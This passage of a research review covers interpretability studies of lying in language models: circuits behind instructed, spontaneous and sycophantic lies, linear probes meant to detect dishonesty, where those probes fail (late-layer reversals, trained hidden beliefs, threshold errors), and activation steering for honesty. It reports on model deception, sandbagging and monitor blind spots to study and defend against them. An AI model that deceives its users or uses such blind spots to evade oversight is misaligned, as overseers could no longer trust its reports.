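Campbell and colleagues also trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Many probes trained on honest runs worked on lying runs in the earlier layers, but some were right as little as 10% of the time in the later ones. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the direction from false to true separately in honest and lying runs. The two directions were nearly the same in early layers, began to separate around layer 9, and were almost opposite by the later layers. This held across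 many wordings of the instruction to lie, and when they told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion.

This means that a truth probe trained on honest answers could classify a lie as true if it monitored a late layer. A probe for the instruction to lie could instead flag a truthful answer as a lie. In some runs, the model answered truthfully despite being instructed to lie, but its activations along the direction that separated lying prompts from honest ones still looked like those from runs where it lied as instructed.

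A few attention heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the model's answer, while the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Patching the important heads also increased the reversal. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the lie and the reversal have a common cause.

They also found a reversal in a task that involves no lying. The model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view, and the direction representing left and right reversed between the early and late layers. Reversing a representation may therefore be a general way of adapting an answer to the prompt. If the same heads do this in both tasks, which the experiment did not establish, switching them off to prevent lies would also make the model worse at taking another point of view.

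### Lies without an instruction

A circuit for following the instruction "lie" might have no role when a model deceives without being told to. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, tested this on four models that write out their reasoning before answering. They put each model in five situations that rewarded deception but included no instruction to deceive, such as a card game with bluffing and the sale of a used car with hidden defects.

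To find when a model became committed to deceiving, researchers cut off its reasoning after a sentence and generated 50 continuations. The share of deceptive continuations estimates the chance of deception at that point. If it rises from 20% to 70% after one sentence, for example, that sentence marks a commitment. Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of deceptive runs had a single-sentence jump of more than 30 percentage points, usually somewhat past the middle of the reasoning. The rest had no jump that large, so even the decision to deceive can be spread over several sentences.

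Merrill and Srivastava then used the card game to find the smallest set of heads that halved the probability of the committing sentence when they replaced the heads' activations with ones from an honest continuation. The sets ranged from 8 heads in one model (0.8% of the total) to 128 in another (8.3%). In the other four situations, replacing the activations of the same heads reduced the probability of such sentences by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Doing the same with random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%.

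This is the best evidence that a deception circuit can carry over to new settings. But the researchers measured how likely the model was to write one particular sentence, and the model might still have told the same lie in other words. Some of the "deception" may also have been error, because in a maze task they counted any advice that did not follow a shortest route as deceptive.

Sycophantic lies seem to involve some of the same attention heads as instructed ones. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked the heads of twelve models by how much their output changed between a user's correct and incorrect opinions, and again by how much it changed between true and false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. The second task involves no lying, although Pandey calls it "factual lying". When Pandey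 instructed seven of the models to lie, between 25% and 74% of the top heads matched those for sycophancy. This overlap is smaller, but still at least five times what chance would predict.

Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model resist a user who is wrong. The heads that Huan and colleagues removed had the opposite role, since the model lied less without them. A circuit for honesty may therefore contain some components that make the model more honest and others that make it less so.

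In models with 70 billion parameters, ablating the shared heads no longer showed that they were necessary, although patching them still changed the answer. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in larger models. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from two versions of one model, and confirming it would require finding the backup routes and removing them too.

### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

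Models can also produce falsehoods because they fail to detect that they lack the relevant information. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku detects this. In their account, the model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress that default. A hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to activate these features but the model lacks the fact the user wants.

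Other evidence supports part of this account. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions that detect whether a model recognises something, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about things it had learned about. Recognising a name and recalling the associated facts are therefore at least partly separate steps.

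Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models on questions that could not be answered from what the models knew or had in front of them. They measured each model's preference just before its reply as

margin = score of the likeliest token that begins an answer − score of the likeliest token that begins "I don't know" or similar

A positive margin means the model will probably answer. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. If earlier layers contribute 6 and later layers contribute −4, the margin is 2, so the model will probably answer.

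The researchers found that a median of 5.2% of components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) accounted for the decision to answer or abstain. Components that favoured answering tended to come earlier in the network. Those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision, so the margin still favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions.

Surprisingly, removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more. The ablation switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues had classified components as promoting answering if they contributed more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Removing them therefore removed much of the models' ability to distinguish the two kinds of question, rather than a push towards answering.

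The components were more useful for detection. A small classifier using their contributions separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.757 for one using the same number of random components. That advantage might shrink in larger sets, as it did for H-Neurons.

### Two routes to a truth signal

The signal a hallucination probe detects can also come from more than one source. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested this in 12 models on four sets of questions. They trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether its answer was a hallucination. Then they blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". They called the signal question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed, and answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

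This test alone would not show that there are two routes. The researchers sorted the cases by whether the verdict changed, so the two groups were bound to differ on that measure. But they also ran two further tests:

- They replaced key words in the question with words from another question. The probe's verdict changed much more often in the question-anchored cases.
- They removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. The verdict hardly changed in the answer-anchored cases but changed considerably in the others.

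Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to be about well-known people and things. For obscure ones, the probe relied more on the answer itself. Perhaps a model can compare the answer with the relevant fact if it has that fact, and otherwise can detect only whether the answer looks plausible.

Blocking one of the two routes was enough to change the probe's classification in many cases, so they aren't simply backups for each other. Taking the route into account also improved detection. For Llama-3-8B on one set of questions, adjusting attention to the question according to the predicted route raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.791. These results concern the probe's classifications, though, and the model may not use either signal when it produces an answer.

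### What patching can miss

Most of the evidence for lying circuits comes from patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another and finds only components whose activity differs between the two. A head that helps recall "Canberra" may behave identically whether the model is about to state the fact or lie about it. Copying its activation would change nothing, even though both answers depend on it. Comparing honest with lying instructions is therefore likely to reveal the steps that respond to the instruction and miss the recall that comes before them. Comparing prompts about two different countries under the same instruction would pick out other components.

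Patching one component at a time can also miss redundancy. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, made Mistral-7B dishonest by adding a dishonesty direction at layer 15, then copied components from the steered run into an ordinary one. Many heads contributed, but each only slightly. The effect was much larger when they copied certain pairs of attention or MLP layers together. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million sets of three.

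Golechha and Dao's result looks more diffuse than the one from Campbell and colleagues. This may be because Golechha and Dao studied the after-effects of an artificial push, which may spread through the network differently from a lie the model produces itself. The prompts may also explain the difference, since Golechha and Dao asked for advice about situations such as cheating in an exam, while Campbell and colleagues asked for one word, "True" or "False".

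One-word answers make patching easier but leave out much of what people mean by dishonesty. Golechha and Dao give the example of a reply that begins by telling a student to confess to cheating, then advises them to claim they got the answer themselves. A researcher who measured only the first word would score this reply as honest.

Patching also changes only a model's activity, so it can't show which weights contain the knowledge behind a lie.

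### When "spread out" means "not yet understood"

Critics can fairly object that a claim about a distributed mechanism is hard to refute, because researchers can call the circuit small if they find ten important heads and large if they find a thousand. The number of heads also depends on the chosen threshold. Merrill and Srivastava looked for heads that could halve the probability of a sentence, and would probably have needed more heads to reduce it by 90%.

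Whether a mechanism looks spread out also depends on the units chosen. If 46 attention heads all write along one direction in the residual stream, the signal is spread across 46 heads but can be localized to that direction. Plaut and McClelland made the same point about their reading model. A mechanism that looks diffuse when researchers count heads might look simple in terms of units that nobody has identified yet.

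The circuit view is testable when it predicts what will happen if a particular step fails. If a model has separate steps for recalling a fact, processing an instruction to lie and reversing the answer, damaging recall should cause mistakes in both honest and lying runs. Damaging the step that processes the instruction should make the model answer truthfully without affecting its recall of facts. Huan and colleagues come closest to the second result, but none of these studies has tested every step of a lie in this way. An engineer would need that kind of evidence to change the step that turns a correctly recalled fact into a false answer without damaging the model's knowledge.

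## Whether honesty is one thing, and what that means for probes

People call it dishonest to invent a fact, to deny knowing one, to leave one out, or to agree with someone who is wrong. A single probe can detect all of these only if they share something inside the model. Plaut and McClelland asked what makes many different pieces of toast "one thing" that a cell could represent, and the same question applies to honesty. Having one word for honesty doesn't show that it is one thing inside the model, and the attention heads behind instructed lies only partly overlap with those behind sycophantic lies.

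### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues tested this in most detail. According to their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", a model has some directions that separate true from false statements on every subject, some that work for only one kind of statement, and others in between. They began with five kinds of truth:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
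| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

The researchers added two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lies, a model switches to the answer of a user who claims expertise. For what they call expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then supplied true and false statements as its reply. The user in this setting expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the true statements as the lies. They also used three existing tests, in which models hide insider trading, deliberately do badly on an evaluation (sandbagging), or lie while playing a role.

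In Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The labels may explain part of this failure. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to rank true and false statements in the wrong order. A statement the model represents as true isn't a lie just because the user expected a false one. Swapping the labels would raise the score to about 0.72, which is moderately good transfer.

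Sycophantic lies are harder to explain away, but they may also be mislabeled. One of the invented users was a physics professor at Stanford, and a professor's opinion is a reason to reconsider an answer. If the model changed its mind, its new answer was not a lie, and a truth probe should not flag it. The model switched its answer on 8.5% of questions, and less often when it was confident, which is consistent with either honest persuasion or flattery. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases in which the original answer was correct, but an expert can also persuade someone to abandon a correct answer.

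A probe trained on sycophantic lies did detect them, so the activations differ between switched and original answers. The difference could be a trace of the abandoned answer, even if the model no longer represents the new answer as false.

### One probe for every kind

A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist, but probes trained on one kind do not find them.

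Earlier work on negation shows how this can happen. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements often misjudged the negated versions, and took this as a reason to doubt that such probes detect truth at all. Bürger and colleagues later explained these failures with two directions, one for truth in general and one whose meaning reverses when a statement contains "not". In this example, the first unit carries the general signal and the second carries a stronger one that reverses:

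| Statement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| The sky is green | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| The sky is not green | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| The sky is not blue | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the first two statements has weights (1, 2) and misclassifies both negated statements. Training on all four gives weights (1, 0), which classify every statement correctly. The general signal was present in both training sets, but the first probe relied mostly on the other signal.

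A probe trained on all kinds of lies together can also succeed when there is no general signal. Suppose that inventing a fact raises one unit by two standard deviations, flattery raises a different unit by the same amount, and the units vary independently. A probe that reads only the first unit has an AUROC of 0.92 for inventions and 0.5, or chance, for flattery. A probe that adds the two units has an AUROC of 0.84 for both, although the two kinds of lie share no signal. With larger shifts, the combined probe would detect each kind almost as well as a probe that reads only the relevant unit. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

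A probe that sums specific signals should detect only the kinds of lie in its training data, while one that reads a shared signal should also detect new kinds. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five datasets from Liars' Bench (a public collection of honest and dishonest replies) and a sixth set of statements made under honest and dishonest instructions. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on five averaged 0.850 on the sixth, and 0.915 when the researchers left out false denials of dangerous knowledge. More varied training therefore helped with unfamiliar lies, which a sum of unrelated signals would not explain. However, the datasets may share features other than dishonesty, such as a prompt that puts the model under pressure.

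### When do two probes agree?

Comparing the directions of two probes can help show whether they detect the same thing, but plain cosine similarity is a poor measure for this because it weights every dimension equally. Most of the variation in Ying and colleagues' data lies along fewer than 100 directions in an 8,192-dimensional space, so two probes can differ greatly in dimensions that hardly affect their scores.

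They therefore weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary:

weighted cosine = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each unit varies and how far the units vary together. Suppose there are two units that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their plain cosine is

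(1 × 1 + 3 × −3) / (√10 × √10) = −8/10 = −0.8

which suggests that they are nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × −3) / (100 × 1² + 1 × 3²) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

so the probes usually agree. They disagree about the second unit, but that unit barely changes.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other (R² = 0.98), while the plain cosine accounted for 56%. A low plain cosine between two probes therefore doesn't show that they detect different things, which undermines a common argument for separate kinds of truth.

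The 0.98 figure is less impressive as evidence about how models represent truth. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the same kind of data and was nearly perfect, so its scores closely follow the labels. Correlating the other probe's scores with those scores is therefore almost the same as measuring how well the other probe detects lies. Al Zami and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama-3.3-70B, where the weighted cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.82, against 0.19 for the plain cosine. Correlating a probe's scores directly with the labels did better still, at 0.93. An engineer also can't rely on the weighted cosine for warning about a new kind of lie, because training the second probe requires labelled examples of it.

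### Removing one kind of truth at a time

Ying and colleagues then looked for general and specific directions separately. They trained a probe on all the kinds together and subtracted its direction from every activation, much as Lee and colleagues subtracted selfishness from their brain-scan classifier. They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the kind.

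After removing the directions shared by all or several kinds, they trained probes on each kind alone. These probes remained accurate on the kind they were trained on but were close to chance on the others, so some directions do seem specific to one kind. Those directions may not represent truth, though. An AI model wrote most of the false statements by altering true ones, so a probe could learn patterns in how the model altered statements about fiction, for instance, without detecting falsehood.

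In another experiment, the researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to judge one of the five kinds of truth, then trained new probes on the other kinds. Each new probe still worked on its own kind. Some also transferred to other kinds as before, while others failed on particular kinds that the researchers had not erased. These selective failures suggest that some kinds share directions that others don't, since erasing a single direction common to all kinds should have damaged every probe, and erasing a separate direction should have affected only its own kind. Ying and colleagues estimate that most of the signal is in directions shared by three to six kinds.

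### Before and after post-training

Training a model to be an assistant seems to separate its representation of sycophantic lies from that of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with the chat models made from them. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

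The researchers suggest that this change could explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but it might equally be a side effect of the same training. The finding also depends somewhat on how the researchers fitted the probes. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only with a stronger penalty on large weights, the same setting that produced the Llama figures here.

### Evidence for a shared signal

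The best-known evidence that a probe can generalise comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They trained a probe on simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that Goldowsky-Dill's team left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't use whether the completed statement was true. It saw "The blue whale is the" but not whether "largest" or "smallest" came next. The probe nevertheless had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation.

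Cooney and colleagues later found an error in how the published code set the probe's threshold. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies, but the corrected figure was 73.2%. Other researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. The probes may partly detect that the model is making something up, whether or not it is deceiving anyone.

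Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports even better transfer. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history in a small Qwen model. But every lie followed a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe that detected the game would also have scored perfectly, as Nyoma acknowledges. In a harder test that changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies, the average AUROC was 0.821. This is better evidence of a shared signal because the original prompt format can't explain it.

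Nyoma also came close to testing a lie against an honest mistake with the same wording. One version of GPT-2 learned correct answers to a set of questions, but wrong ones when the prompt contained a trigger word. Another learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma compared them by a measure called residual rank,

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

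where the singular values show how much of the activity lies along each of its main directions. A high value means that eight directions don't summarise the activity well. In the smaller GPT-2, it was 0.165 for the triggered lies and 0.077 for the same wrong answers from the other version.

Nyoma takes the difference as a sign of conflict between the lie and the model's knowledge. But the trigger also made the prompt longer, and residual rank rises with length. In a separate test on Qwen, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones and still found a difference. The padding was a repeated "Note:", which adds length but little variety, so the control may not have been strict enough.

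### Evidence for several kinds of dishonesty

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe will detect every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. They therefore used separate instructions for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and white lies.

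A probe with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten test sets. The best all-purpose probe reached 0.721, while choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each test set gave 0.797. The largest gain was on questions from the MASK benchmark, where models lie under pressure. The standard probe scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

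These comparisons are biased towards the specialised probes, because the researchers chose the best one for each test set after seeing the results. But luck doesn't fully explain the probes' advantage. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a test set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

Many of the probes also detected types of deception they were not meant for. When Natarajan and colleagues made new examples of each of the 16 types, the probe meant for that type was among the top three for only eight of them, though this is still better than chance. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores (an average correlation of 0.85). Grouped by how similar their probes' scores were, the 16 types fell into four groups. The evidence therefore supports several kinds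 of dishonesty, but fewer than English has words for.

The representations of instructed and spontaneous lies also partly overlap. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact, a question about it, and either an instruction to deceive or a situation that provided a reason to. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, compared with 0.011 expected by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999, while the best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones.

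The difference may arise because a probe trained on instructed lies can succeed by detecting the instruction, which spontaneous lies lack. Instructed lies are easier to collect, and many probes are trained on them. Distinctions between types of lie transferred much less well. A classifier trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

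Even truth and falsehood may not be opposite ends of one direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for true statements, false ones and statements that are neither, across 16 models. Their "neither" statements used made-up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The directions for true and false were not exactly opposite, as they would be if the three kinds lay along one line with "neither" in the middle. Probes with only two categories often confidently classified the made-up statements as true or false. The "neither" probe might partly be detecting unfamiliar names. Still, a lie detector that treats everything not clearly true as false could flag a model as lying when it merely lacks information.

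### Personas as a remedy

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to keep probes from learning the quirks of one dataset. They asked small Llama models to play eight deceptive roles, such as spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each role and found the three directions along which the roles differed most. They then gave the probe only three numbers for each reply, its positions along those directions, instead of thousands.

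This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets but somewhat reduced performance on the training data. Sycophancy was still a problem. The five sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, so sycophancy may not be one thing.

The remedy had mixed results in larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes using the three persona numbers transferred worse than ordinary probes (0.639 against 0.732). A simpler method, which subtracts the average honest role from the average deceptive one, reached 0.832. Adding ten roles about knowing things and denying knowledge raised the score to 0.916. The expanded version beat ordinary probes on three of four models but failed on Qwen2.5-72B.

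Some of the expanded direction's success came from wording. On Llama, when true and false denials of knowledge used the same words, it scored 0.721, while the best of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733 on the same replies. In an outside competition with new kinds of lie, the expanded direction averaged 0.705 and an ordinary probe trained on instructed statements averaged 0.784. Role-play may help find a broader signal, but it is not a dependable replacement for labelled lies.

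### Lies that models learn in training

A deployed model might lie because of something it learned in training, without any instruction in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues studied this with 13 models they had trained to hide something. One believed the user was female and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers checked for the hidden belief in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

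They compared these trained lies with lies that the same base models told when prompted. The table shows the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used | 0.85 | 0.52 |
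| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only cases where the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues also used prompts to make ordinary models hide the user's gender in the same way, which helped explain the drop. The probe in the first row did badly on these lies too, so training was not the main reason for its failure. The "did you lie?" probe, however, scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that it had failed for a different reason, namely that training had changed the signal it used.

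### What the three views predict

If one neuron represented dishonesty, a probe that measured it should detect every kind of lie, including kinds absent from its training data. Poor transfer doesn't rule out such a neuron, because a probe trained on many units may rely on other units instead. But nobody has found a neuron that can be used to detect every kind of lie. A defender of localization could propose a separate neuron for each kind, though a detector would then need to include all of them.

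On the direction view, if honesty is a single direction, any probe that finds it should transfer to every kind of lie. If there are a few overlapping directions, probes should transfer within groups of lies but fail between them, and training on more kinds of lies should help with new ones. The results from Ying, Natarajan, Al Zami and their colleagues best fit the version with a few overlapping directions.

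On the circuit view, whether a probe transfers between two kinds of lie depends on whether they share a step and whether the probe uses activations from that step. Luikham's results fit this view well. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies scored 0.604 with activations from the last token of the prompt and 0.981 with activations from the reply. Whether the model would lie may not have been determined before it began to answer. The direction and circuit views can both be right if several processes that produce lies add partly overlapping signals to the residual stream.

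### What a failed probe proves

A probe can fail even when the model has a general signal for dishonesty. The probe may have learned something narrower, as in the negation example, or it may read the wrong layer or tokens. Its threshold may also be in the wrong place. The probe whose balanced accuracy fell to 0.52 on Cooney and colleagues' trained lies still had an AUROC of 0.75. It had a useful signal, but the threshold that worked for ordinary replies no longer separated lies from honest answers.

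The failure does show that this probe, used in this way, would miss these lies, which is enough reason not to rely on it, whatever the model represents. A successful probe calls for similar caution, because it may have detected a shared prompt or phrase rather than honesty.

All these tests also depend on knowing which answers are lies. Luikham labeled spontaneous replies with another model, whose labels matched a human's about 85% of the time on fabrications and 82% on omissions. The model sometimes labeled a reply an omission because the reply left out an irrelevant detail. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will seem to make mistakes.

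A more basic problem with labels for trained lies is that the model may not hold the belief it is supposed to be hiding. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held such beliefs. One, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed the user was male in 23% of tests, so it may be telling the truth when it denies knowing the user's gender.

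Stricter checks help, but they require evidence from a model's reasoning or its other answers that it believes something other than what it asserts. Gathering that evidence is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that this restricts the tests to lies that are detectable in at least some setting. Nobody can yet measure how well a probe would detect a lie that left no other evidence.

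## Whether a signal that detects dishonesty can also correct it

If a probe can detect that a model is lying, pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction sometimes makes the model tell the truth. In other cases, a direction that perfectly separates honest from dishonest answers has no effect on what the model writes, or makes it worse.

### Reading and writing

A probe reads a network's activations and can detect lies only if activity along its direction differs between lies and honest answers. Steering changes the activations, which works only if later layers respond to a change along that direction.

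Let M measure how strongly the model prefers the true answer to the false one. The gradient, g, is a list of how fast M rises as each entry of the activation vector increases. If a researcher adds a small multiple α of a direction v, then

change in M ≈ α(v·g)

If v·g is 0, a small push along v changes nothing, however well v detects lies.

Suppose there are two units. The first is 1 when the model is honest and −1 when it lies, but no later layer uses it. The second is one of many influences on the answer, and it varies between −2 and 2 whether the model is honest or lying. M rises by 3 for each increase of 1 in the second unit, so the gradient g of M is (0, 3).

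| Direction | Separates lies from honest answers? | Change in M when α is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Perfectly | 0 |
| (0, 1) | No | 6 |
| (0.97, 0.26) | Perfectly | 1.56 |

The direction in the last row has some effect on the answer, although it is only 15 degrees from the direction in the first row. A signal like the first unit's could arise as a by-product if an instruction to lie changes the answer and also leaves a separate trace in the activations.

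The formula holds only for small changes, so doubling a change may not double its effect. Because g differs between prompts, tokens and layers, a vector that works in one layer may have no effect a few layers later.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) supports this argument with an experiment on concepts in general. The researchers identified the directions in each layer where a change most affects later computation, and restricted their probes to those directions. The restricted probes detected concepts almost as well as ordinary probes and were better for steering, with a median improvement of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Ordinary probes evidently put much of their weight on directions that the models hardly use.

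The same seems true of truth probes. Tiwari and colleagues changed nearly three times as many answers when they chose autoencoder features by both activity and alignment with the probe as when they used alignment alone.

### The first attempts

Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model generated an answer, they shifted those heads' outputs in the direction associated with true answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with establishing the practice of probing first and then intervening.

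In *Representation Engineering*, published the same year, Zou and colleagues used their honesty vector for both detection and steering. Their detector averaged a probe's scores across layers to rate each token as the model wrote it, according to *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*. To steer a model, they added the vector to its activations, which in some examples made it answer truthfully despite an instruction to lie.

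Both teams used TruthfulQA to measure improvement, so their gains could come from fewer mistakes as well as fewer lies. Ren and colleagues later reported that representation engineering can improve honesty on MASK, which scores lies separately from mistakes.

### Detectors that don't steer

The clearest failure concerns hallucination. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70% of the time, even though a probe on its activations separated invented names from real ones perfectly (AUROC 1.0) from layer 5 onwards.

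The researchers then tried to use this information to make the model decline to answer. Adding the difference of means between invented and real names instead made the model make up more answers, which means v·g in the formula had the wrong sign. Removing the activity along another direction that detected invented names had almost no effect on the model's next word.

They had more success with directions taken from the model's output weights. One that promoted cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. Its cosine similarity to a direction that promoted refusal words was only 0.12, so they rotated it 15 degrees towards that direction. On new questions, this raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible invented names. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things.

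That is a large improvement over leaving the model alone, but it doesn't show that the rotation helped, because Galeone and colleagues did not try the unrotated direction on these questions. In a smaller test with 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

A signal that detects a behavior can sometimes control it too. The same model normally puts a line of formatting marks around computer-readable output, and a single direction both detected this behavior and stopped it every time. The choice of format is close to the final output, whereas the model still has to turn a signal that "Norlandia" is unfamiliar into a refusal.

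Other researchers have found similar gaps between detecting errors and correcting them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a probe could detect a model's medical errors, but adding a fixed vector to the model's activations did not correct them. Erasing the information the probe used lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was using it. A model can therefore depend on a signal even when adding a vector along it does not correct the answer.

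In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma found a direction that separated lies from honest answers, but subtracting it restored the truth in none of eight cases. Adding it to honest runs removed the correct word from all eight answers, but the model wrote confused, story-like text, with "Snowfall" in place of Everest. The first scoring rule counted all eight answers as lies, while a stricter rule that required a plausible false answer counted none. Counting any wrong answer as a lie can therefore make damage to the model's output look like control over its honesty.

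### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues compared the steering effects of the general and specific truth directions they had found. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question, they measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after steering. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. This means that the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. The direction specific to sycophantic lies did more harm than the general one.

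These effects were small, and largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. The specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, without making the right one more likely. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering, perhaps because they are combinations of specific directions and only the specific ones affect the output.

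The experiment is weak evidence about honesty, though, because nothing in it encouraged the models to lie, so a vector that only stopped lies would have had nothing to correct. The general direction also came partly from examples of sycophancy, which have little to do with recalling a fact. A fairer comparison would steer a model that is about to give a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one.

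### The best place to read and the best place to write

Luikham made that kind of comparison with Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt contained the relevant fact, so the model always had access to the truth. Luikham took deception directions either from the last token of the prompt or from the tokens of the reply, and subtracted them in layers 19 to 32 while the model wrote. Another model scored each reply for deception from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores, and lower scores mean less deception.

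| Kind of deception | No steering | Instructed direction, from prompt | Instructed direction, from reply | Spontaneous direction, from prompt | Spontaneous direction, from reply |
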